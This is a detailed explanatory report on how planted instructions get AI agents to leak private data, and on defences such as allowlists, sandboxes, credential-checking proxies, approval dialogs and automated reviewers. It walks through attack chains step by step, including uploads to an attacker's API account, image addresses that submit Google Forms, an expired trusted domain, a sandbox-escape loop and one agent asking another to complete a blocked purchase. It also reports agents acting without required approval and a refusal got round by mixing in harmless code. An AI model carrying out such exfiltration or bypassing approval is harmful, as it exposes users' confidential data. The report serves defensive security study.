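Lockdown Mode doesn't change Codex's internet access settings, which leaves a separate gap. A developer can give Codex internet access, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", and limit both the sites it may contact and the kinds of request it may make. Allowing only read-only requests wouldn't stop Codex from leaking data through the addresses it opens, for the reason *The Read-Only Lie* gives.

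For connected apps, OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the effects of each action. It rates the following as high risk and recommends against them:

- Any action in an app that the organisation doesn't trust, including reading. OpenAI doesn't explain why reading is on this list, but a request to read something also sends information to whoever runs the app.
- Write actions in a trusted app if the administrator can't be sure that an attacker won't see the result.

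It rates these as medium risk:

- Write actions in a trusted app whose results only trusted people can see.
- Read actions in a trusted app. These are less likely to carry data out, but they can bring in private data for an attacker to steal by another route.
- Searches of an index that the administrator manages. These cause fewer outside requests, but can still expose sensitive information.

The page has no low-risk category.

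On a personal account, the assistant in the mailbox example may not be able to check the mail, because Lockdown Mode can block live access to the mail provider. In a managed workspace, the administrator could let it read mail but not send any. It could then open the hospital's email and summarise a cached copy of the web page in the same chat. The planted paragraph might still distort the summary, but the assistant couldn't leak the diagnosis by opening web addresses. If the administrator also lets the assistant send mail to anyone, the attacker can use the paragraph to tell it to email them the diagnosis, and the cache doesn't prevent that.

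## Attacks through permitted destinations and displayed content

Few agents can work from cached pages alone. A coding agent has to download software libraries, and an agent that updates a customer database has to reach that database. Developers of such agents usually allow network access only to a few sites they trust. To steal the diagnosis, an attacker then needs either a place on one of those sites that he can read or another program that will send a request on the agent's behalf.

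### How a network sandbox enforces a list of sites

A domain allowlist names the hosts that an agent may contact and usually permits any URL on them. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends a strict allowlist for agents in regular use. In its example, an agent that copies records from a customer database into Salesforce can reach only those two services. The paper claims that this keeps the agent from sending data to third-party servers, whatever instructions an attacker has planted.

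To enforce such a list, developers commonly run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three kinds. The chat product claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in an isolated environment that lasts one session and cannot access files on the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and uses restrictions built into the operating system, which block network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. That code can open only the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

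Requests from the sandbox go through a proxy, which checks each destination against the list of permitted destinations. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes how this works in another Anthropic product. The sandbox sets the proxy's address in ten variables so that programs written in different languages all send their traffic through it. The address comes with a signed token, which in Pluto's session listed seven permitted hosts and was valid for four hours.

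A list of permitted destinations can stop attacks that the model does not resist. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. The company concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

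However, the list covers only traffic that goes through the proxy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass the network controls entirely. Cowork browses in the user's own Chrome, which runs outside the virtual machine with all of the user's logins.

### Files uploaded to an attacker's account

Traffic that goes through the proxy can still reach an attacker. Large online services serve millions of customers from one domain, and an attacker can be one of them. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on products from several companies, but none of their reports describes a criminal using the same route.

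Google's code editor Antigravity made it especially easy to steal keys through a permitted site. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* identifies the site that received the stolen keys as webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

Anthropic's mistake was harder to see. In 2025 it gave Claude's code sandbox access to the network, by default only to "package managers", the sites from which programmers download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, from October 2025, reports that the first entry on the list was api.anthropic.com. Programs use that host to send work to Claude, and it also accepts file uploads. Each upload goes to the account whose API key comes with the request. Rehberger's attack used this as follows:

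1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions.
2. Claude looks up the user's last conversation and writes it to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file, using an API key that the attacker put in the document.
4. The request goes to a permitted host, so it gets through, and the file appears in the attacker's account.

A single upload could carry 30 megabytes. An agent that leaked data by choosing which of 36 links to open would need about 46 million requests to send the same amount.

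Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then kept refusing, mainly because an API key in plain text looked suspicious. Encoding the key didn't reliably help. He eventually got the attack through by mixing in harmless code, such as lines that print a greeting.

He reported the flaw on 25 October, and the ticket was closed an hour later on the grounds that model safety issues were out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope, but the attack route remained open.

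In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same attack on it. The user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file that poses as a skill, a set of instructions for Claude. The file also contains instructions in one-point white text. Claude then uploads the largest file it can find, a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asks for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a second test the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

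In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) showed that an attack could start from a link instead of a document. A link can open Claude.ai with a prompt already filled in, and certain HTML tags in the link could carry extra instructions that the text box didn't display. When the user pressed Enter, Claude searched the user's earlier conversations for sensitive information and uploaded what it found to the attacker's account. The attack worked in an ordinary session with no connected apps. Anthropic fixed the hidden instructions first. According to Luz's post, last updated in May 2026, the company was still addressing the other issues, including the upload route.

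### Whose credential the request carries

Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic later did this for Cowork. An ordinary proxy can identify the host an encrypted request is going to, but it can't read the API key inside. Anthropic therefore put its own proxy in the virtual machine. This proxy intercepts and reads requests to Anthropic's API and forwards only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't do this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

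Here the outbound gate depends on the credential gate. Elsewhere, a credential gate keeps the user's secrets away from the agent. In Cowork, the proxy also keeps someone else's credential out of the agent's requests, and without that check the allowlist does not confine the data. For uploads to Anthropic, the check seems to be enough. If planted text gets Claude to upload the diagnosis, the file goes to the user's own account, which the attacker can't open.

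The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, though, which is a weakness. Anthropic says that only two of the machine's six isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of it, and the proxy is presumably not one of them. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Accomplish AI found a way for Cowork to get out of its virtual machine and reach files on a Mac. The version of Cowork released afterwards runs in the cloud by default.

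The same repair might work for other sites, depending on what other functions those sites offer. Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it.

| Function on a permitted domain | Who can read the data | Does it help to require the user's own credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a file in a private account | The owner of the account | Yes, because it rules out the attacker's account |
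| Submitting a public form | The owner of the form | No, because the form needs no login |
| Fetching or redirecting to another address | The owner of that address | No, because the data leaves the permitted domain |
| Sending, sharing or commenting | Anyone the user's account may write to | No, because the credential is the correct one |

Rehberger suspected that other sites on Claude's default list would allow attacks like his. GitHub was also on the list. An attacker could in principle supply his own GitHub token, and a credential check would stop that. But a user's own GitHub login can also post text publicly.

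The gate, like a credential broker, has to check the destination again after every redirect. In a redirect, a server answers a request with a different address, which the browser or program then requests automatically. Some trusted sites have a page that redirects to any address the visitor supplies. An attacker can tell the agent to open such a page and supply the attacker's address with the diagnosis at the end. OpenAI raised this objection to lists of trusted sites.

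Luz found a page like this on claude.com that redirected visitors to any site named in the page's address. He used it to bring in victims rather than to take data out. Google checks the host name of the link in an advertisement, so an attacker could buy a search advertisement that displayed claude.com and took anyone who clicked to the prompt with the hidden instructions.

### Images that load in the chat window

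An agent can leak data without making any request itself. Many chat products display answers as web pages and let the model include a picture by writing its address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. When the answer appears, the user's browser requests the picture. If the model has written private data, such as a diagnosis, into the picture's address, the owner of the site hosting the picture receives it. A sandbox around the agent can't block this request because it comes from the user's computer. The picture can be a single pixel, too small to notice.

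Rehberger reported leaks of this kind to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI showed little interest at the time, while Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot that May with a content security policy. With such a policy, a website sends the browser a list of hosts from which a page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser refuses to load them from anywhere else. The policy is in effect a domain allowlist for displayed content, so it fails in similar ways to other domain allowlists.

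When researchers attacked Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, it already had a policy that allowed images only from google.com and its subdomains. Bard had recently gained access to users' personal documents, and the researchers shared a Google document that told it to put data into an image address. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone can run a small program on Google's servers and get an address for it at script.google.com, which the policy allowed. Google said it had fixed the problem.

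The email application Superhuman had a similar flaw. Its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone who creates a form can make a link that fills it in and submits it when opened. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which the user asks for a summary of recent mail. One of the emails, which the user need not have opened, contains instructions for the assistant to write the contents of the others into such a link and display it as an image. The browser submits the form when it tries to load the image.

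One answer sent the attacker the full text of several emails containing financial, legal and medical information, and another sent parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday 8 December and deployed its last fixes on 11 January 2026, the day before the findings were published.

OpenAI's Codex had the same weakness a few months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a planted email got Codex to send whole emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans, to a Google Form. PromptArmor reported the weakness on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time of publication on 21 May.

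A trusted domain can also change hands. Salesforce lets companies put a form on their websites for potential customers, and in 2025 the security firm Noma used one to submit instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent. When an employee asked Agentforce about the submission, it collected the email addresses of other potential customers and wrote them into the address of an image on my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce had let that domain's registration expire, but its policy still listed the domain as trusted. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the domain was for sale for $5. Willison (2025) says the researchers registered it and received the data in their server's logs.

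Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Between those dates, Salesforce regained the domain. On 8 September it began checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. This check does more than regaining the domain, because it also blocks attackers' domains that were never trusted. But someone still has to notice when a trusted domain's registration lapses.

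Some permitted hosts fetch other addresses on request, which makes them relays. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes two demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot. In EchoLeak (2025), the content security policy blocked images from the attacker's site, so the researchers used a Microsoft Teams address that fetches pages to preview them. SearchLeak (June 2026) used Bing's image search. The model wrote a Bing address that contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the user's data, and Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address. The browser followed the policy in both cases because it contacted only Microsoft.

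Copilot's second safeguard was a step that made images in its answers harmless. In SearchLeak, the browser loaded the image while the answer was still arriving, before that step had run.

Permitting only a particular folder on a shared host protects less than a developer might expect, because after a redirect the browser checks only the host and ignores the rest of the address. trackr.live recommends approving a specific resource and its owner, and rejecting any service that fetches an address supplied by the caller.

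### Link previews and messages opened later

When somebody posts a link in a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram, the app requests the page to show a preview of its title and picture. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) relays Rehberger's warning that an attacker can get an agent in such an app to post a link containing private data. The app's request then sends the data to the attacker, even if nobody clicks the link. Developers can tell Slack not to preview the links in an agent's messages.

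PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw was still exposed to data exfiltration through link previews in its default configuration for Telegram. Turning previews off takes one line in OpenClaw's configuration file. An allowlist for the agent's own requests would not have helped, because the agent only has to contact Telegram.

The attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that PromptArmor published in May 2026 also relied on displayed content. Microsoft's documentation says that the agent asks for permission before it sends an email or a Teams message, but it did not ask before messaging its own user. The attack used such a message to display images from the attacker's site, with stolen pre-authenticated download links in the image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

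The attack began with a skill file that the user had found online. An attacker had planted five of its 81 lines. The attack succeeded in all five trials. If a user schedules such an agent to run regularly, the theft may repeat with nobody present.

The user may open the message hours after the agent has finished, so cutting the agent's network access at the end of a session doesn't prevent the leak. To prevent it, the app that displays the message has to block external images, or the agent has to send plain text.

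PromptArmor considers the problem a risk of the product's design and doesn't mention a fix by Microsoft. It advises administrators to block file downloads from SharePoint, where many companies keep their documents. This prevents the agent from obtaining download links, but it also prevents users from downloading the files, printing them or opening them in Word. It wouldn't protect the diagnosis, which is short enough for the agent to write directly into the image's address.

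Another flaw in Copilot Cowork let code in the agent's sandbox reach the internet. The sandbox was meant to block network access, but a service outside it copied files in and out, and would copy a file from any web address. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* described a skill containing a malicious script that used this service to download a file of commands from the attacker's site. The script ran the commands, put the results in another web address on that site, and had the service fetch it, which sent the results to the attacker.

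The researchers could use this loop to read the user's email, files and chat history, and it kept running after the user pressed the stop button. The agent only had to run the script, and no request from inside the sandbox to the attacker reached the allowlist. Applying Lampson's rule about which programs a confined program may call would have exposed the flaw. PromptArmor reported it on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

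### Comments, shared documents and calendar entries

An attacker may not need images, links or a foreign credential if the agent can write somewhere the attacker can read. The agent could put the diagnosis in a comment on a public bug report, in a document the attacker shared with the user, or in a calendar entry that includes the attacker as a guest. In each case, the request goes to a permitted domain with the user's own credential, and the service works as intended.

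Email is the simplest case. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* demonstrates an attack on a sales agent built with OpenAI's tools. The agent reads entries from a Google Form and can look up customer records in Salesforce. When an attacker submits an entry containing malicious instructions, the agent emails the records to the attacker. The developer had added a second language model to catch such instructions, but it did not stop the attack. OpenAI knew of the risk and recommends protections that developers can add.

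An attacker may be able to plant instructions and collect the data in the same chat channel. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* warns that messages from guests and other outsiders can reach the agent, and that the agent posts to Teams channels on the user's behalf. Those posts stay in the channel's history, where a guest who planted the instructions could read them later.

Investigators may find little evidence of such an attack. Anthropic points out that when planted text leads an agent to misuse a trusted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

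To stop such writes, an outbound gate would have to determine who can read the result. For an email, it can check the recipients listed in the request, and Meta's suggestion of permitting only trusted recipients works well there. For a shared document, the request usually identifies the document but not its readers, so the gate would have to query the service for who has access. Access may also change after the write. If an administrator later adds a guest to a channel, the guest may be able to scroll back to the diagnosis.

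The readers may include other agents. After the phishing exercise in February, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Agents could pick up private data in the same way. If an agent without web access posts the diagnosis in a channel, an agent with web access may read it there, and an attacker can then try to steal it from the second agent.

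A developer can remove the agent's ability to write, but many jobs require some writing. Suppose the assistant in the mailbox example also answers meeting invitations. A reply can include a note to the organiser, who may be the attacker, so the developer removes the note and lets the assistant only accept or decline. Each answer can still carry one bit of information. An attacker who controls the assistant and sends ten invitations can receive any of 1,024 combinations of answers, enough to identify one diagnosis from a list of 1,000.

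## Human approval: usage data and tests

A user who checks an agent's actions beforehand may catch a leak that goes through a permitted service with the correct login. For example, the user knows whether they wanted to accept a particular meeting invitation, which an outbound gate can't determine. This works only if the agent requests approval for the right actions and the user still reads each request after answering dozens of others.

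### When the agent asks

Developers can have an agent ask before each action, only when something looks risky, or once in advance. Many products mix these designs.

An agent that asks before each action leaves the most decisions to the user. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before each command or file change. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted them for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

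If the agent asks for approval only when a rule or classifier detects a risk, the user gets fewer requests and may read them more carefully. But the agent won't ask about risks that the rule or classifier misses.

Users who approve a plan, a list of sites or a whole type of action in advance have to judge steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet. Attackers may also have influenced the plan before the user sees it. Zenity's hidden instructions, for example, got Claude to add Google Drive to a plan. Approval can also outlast the task. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but when they reopened an old session, it still had access.

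### What the dialog shows

Suppose the assistant in the mailbox example follows the planted paragraph and tries to open a web address that contains the diagnosis. If the dialog reads "Allow the assistant to open a web page?", most people would approve, because they have just requested that. They would have a reason to refuse if the dialog displayed the diagnosis and a warning that it was about to be sent to a stranger's website.

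OpenAI's Safe Url uses the second kind of dialog for requests that it doesn't block outright. OpenAI applied Safe Url to pages and bookmarks in the Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in deep research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for the user run in a sandbox that shows a consent prompt when it detects unexpected communication.

Many coding agents ask for approval by showing the user a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains. In another 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval.

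Safe Url's dialog doesn't appear if the address passes OpenAI's public-address check, so the user isn't asked about a leak that conveys information through the choice of which public pages to open. When the dialog does appear, the user has to recognise the information being sent. The ShadowLeak attack sent an employee's details in Base64, which few people can read, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the dialog would decode them. OpenAI also hasn't published how often users refuse.

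### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives the number of users or prompts. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate doesn't show whether people notice harmful requests. To learn that, one has to know which requests were harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who judged every request correctly would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who approved everything would approve 100%. The published rates are lower than both, presumably because users also turn down harmless actions that they don't want.

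Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People probably read plans more closely, since there are fewer of them. But a developer can reject a plan because it would produce bad software, so the higher rate doesn't measure caution about security either.

The approval rate leaves out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt, so data on how people avoid prompts seems more informative. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive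 sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts while still limiting what an agent can do. Commands run freely inside it, and the agent asks only when it needs something outside. Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and says it cut prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show whether staff judged the remaining prompts any better. Anthropic also warns that a sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read, so fewer prompts are an improvement for private data only if the network limits are tight.

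### Tests with planted requests

For a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like ordinary coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not why.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer stopped alone.

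Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest Anthropic's data come to measuring approval fatigue directly, although people who answered that many prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. The testers also had no code or data of their own at risk. Anthropic published the study to justify making the automated reviewer the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

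In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people outside the software industry and included requests to read private data. The 113 American participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

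One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table, calculated from Yan's counts, shows how often the unnecessary actions went ahead.

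| Action beyond the task | Participant decides on every action | Model refers risky actions | Participant sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| Reading bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The model referred every action that it should have, but participants still approved nearly half of them. Even a perfect detector therefore protects users only if they reject the actions it flags.

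Rules set in advance did worst, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. For private information, 23 of 35 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked the two unnecessary reads without blocking anything the task required. Participants then approved most of the resulting requests. The designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't explain why this group approved more than the others did. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

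In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unnecessary ones, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants answered just 18 questions in everyday language, whereas the testers were reading shell commands in the middle of other work. Clear wording and short sessions may explain much of the gap, but the studies differ too much to be sure. Yan's participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and the unnecessary actions came from an overeager assistant, not from an attacker trying to make them look normal.

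### Web access gets little scrutiny

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

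Once the model has read private information, the request to open a web page may be the user's last chance to stop a leak.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was higher among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the association remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

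For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. Yet 58.9% said they would never let an agent read email or other personal information.

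Those two answers are compatible if people think of reading source code in one case and their own mail in the other. But a "read-only" action can still expose private data, since even opening a web page can send data out. Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and people may well overstate how carefully they read.

### Actions the user doesn't get to judge

Many products don't ask before an agent reads something. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without review because these tools can't change anything on the computer, but they can still bring private data into the context. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although the ordinary chat mode needed permission for that.

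Other actions don't need approval because a developer has classed them as harmless. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without review, since programmers can inspect and undo the changes, but undoing an edit doesn't help if a later step has already published the file. Copilot Cowork could also message its own user without approval, and PromptArmor used those messages to leak download links.

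An approval setting may also fail to work as labeled. With Claude's "Needs approval" option selected, Michael and Roesner saw the chatbot create an email draft without asking. The browser's records marked the request as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

Asking the user to approve every action still wouldn't catch a leak spread over many links, because the user judges actions one at a time. Even if the dialog showed all the links together, few people would study 40 web addresses to find a pattern.

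A second agent can also finish what the first one wasn't allowed to do. Zenity demonstrated this with Atlas in a user's signed-in Amazon account. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers steered Atlas into adding items to the cart and changing the delivery address to the attacker's. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. The researchers didn't need to trick Rufus, because the request came from a signed-in customer's account.

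OpenAI's safeguard covered the final click, but Atlas had another way to make the purchase. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to share a private file could ask the storage service's assistant to share it. To prevent this, the agent's safeguards would have to treat asking another assistant to do something the same as doing it. Alternatively, the service could ask the account's owner for confirmation somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the owner's phone.

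Zenity reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It had already planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

### Automated reviewers

Because people miss so much, some developers now have a language model handle most approvals. Anthropic's auto mode does this for Claude Code and has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026.

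Actions that aren't exempt, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the classifier checks the action again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

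The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and withholds tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate filter scans the tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

Anthropic has published several error rates for the system.

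| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had asked for | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety firm, after improvements | Not published | 7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 7% includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic to help improve the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

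Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did far worse in an independent stress test, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios that deliberately left the user's wishes ambiguous. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so the result reflects the exemptions as much as the classifier's judgement.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helps, because only 0.09% succeeded on average without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. In OpenAI's Codex coding agent, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, so that reviewer seems to have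 stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that got past the model. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

Anthropic compared real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with paid testers, because a language model graded the harm and people who preferred manual approval may have been doing different work.

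Attackers can also mislead a human approver or an automated reviewer about what an action will do. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the researcher paraphrases Anthropic as calling auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

For coding work, an automated reviewer still looks better than a tired person. It is less clear how much it helps protect the diagnosis. The classifier isn't given the hospital's email, because the email arrived as a tool result. It could flag a web address that visibly contains medical information, but if the agent opens one of several ordinary pages, the classifier can't detect that the choice depends on the diagnosis.

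### What the user would have to see

In the mailbox example, the user asked for a summary of a web page. If the assistant asks only for permission to open another page, the user has no reason to think of the hospital and will probably agree.

The dialog would have to show the diagnosis in readable form, next to the name of the receiving site. Most people would then presumably refuse, unless they had already clicked through 50 other dialogs that day.

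Even that may not be enough if the request seems to fit the task. In OpenAI's test of the email about restructuring, the user had asked ChatGPT to research a new employee process. A dialog could have shown an employee's name and address being sent to a "compliance validation system", and a busy manager might have thought this was part of the process. To refuse, the manager would need to know that a stranger had suggested the destination, and preferably who owned it.

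If the agent has translated or encoded the diagnosis, the user has to rely on information about its source. A useful dialog might show that the agent used an email from the hospital to write this part of the address. The application can show this only if it has tracked which data went into the request.

The user's decision is harder still if the attacker offers one page for each medical condition. The user would have to see that the planted paragraph listed several hundred such pages and that the agent picked this one because of the diagnosis. The application would also have to explain this before the agent made its first request.

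## Experiments that measure how often private data leaks

When an agent doesn't ask for approval, its user sees only the finished answer, which rarely reveals a leak. Researchers therefore count leaks by recording the agent's network requests. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silent Egress* with an agent that summarises a web page while it has a secret in its context, much like the assistant in the mailbox example.

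### Counting requests to the attacker's server

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, ran the experiment on local machines. They built a simple agent around the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and set up two servers, one to host malicious pages and one to act as the attacker's and record every request it received. The user always sent the same message, asking the agent to summarise a page. The agent automatically loaded a preview of the page into its context, which also contained a made-up secret such as an API key. The preview included instructions to send the secret to the attacker's address, supposedly to check the connection.

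The researchers put this text in the page's title, description, body or links. They had the agent open the page directly or through redirects, and told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. No request reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked normal, so software that checks only the answer would have missed those attacks.

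Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. By the published rates, a request got through in 238 of 240 runs when the model had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to send pieces. Lan and colleagues argue that splitting also makes a leak harder to notice, because the first request contained a recognisable part of the secret in only 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others. But the model may have put the wrong text in many of those requests. The paper also reports that part of the secret appeared in the first three requests less often (16%) than in the first one alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The complete results don't include how often all four pieces arrived, so it's unclear how often an attacker could have reassembled the secret.

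### Warnings to the model and blocks in code

The researchers then tested defences on one of the 16 combinations. In this combination, the agent opened the page directly, and text planted in the page's body asked for the whole secret. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
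| Markers around text from the web | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

Despite a warning never to follow instructions from web content, the model followed them in 20 of 30 runs. With markers added as well, it followed them in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

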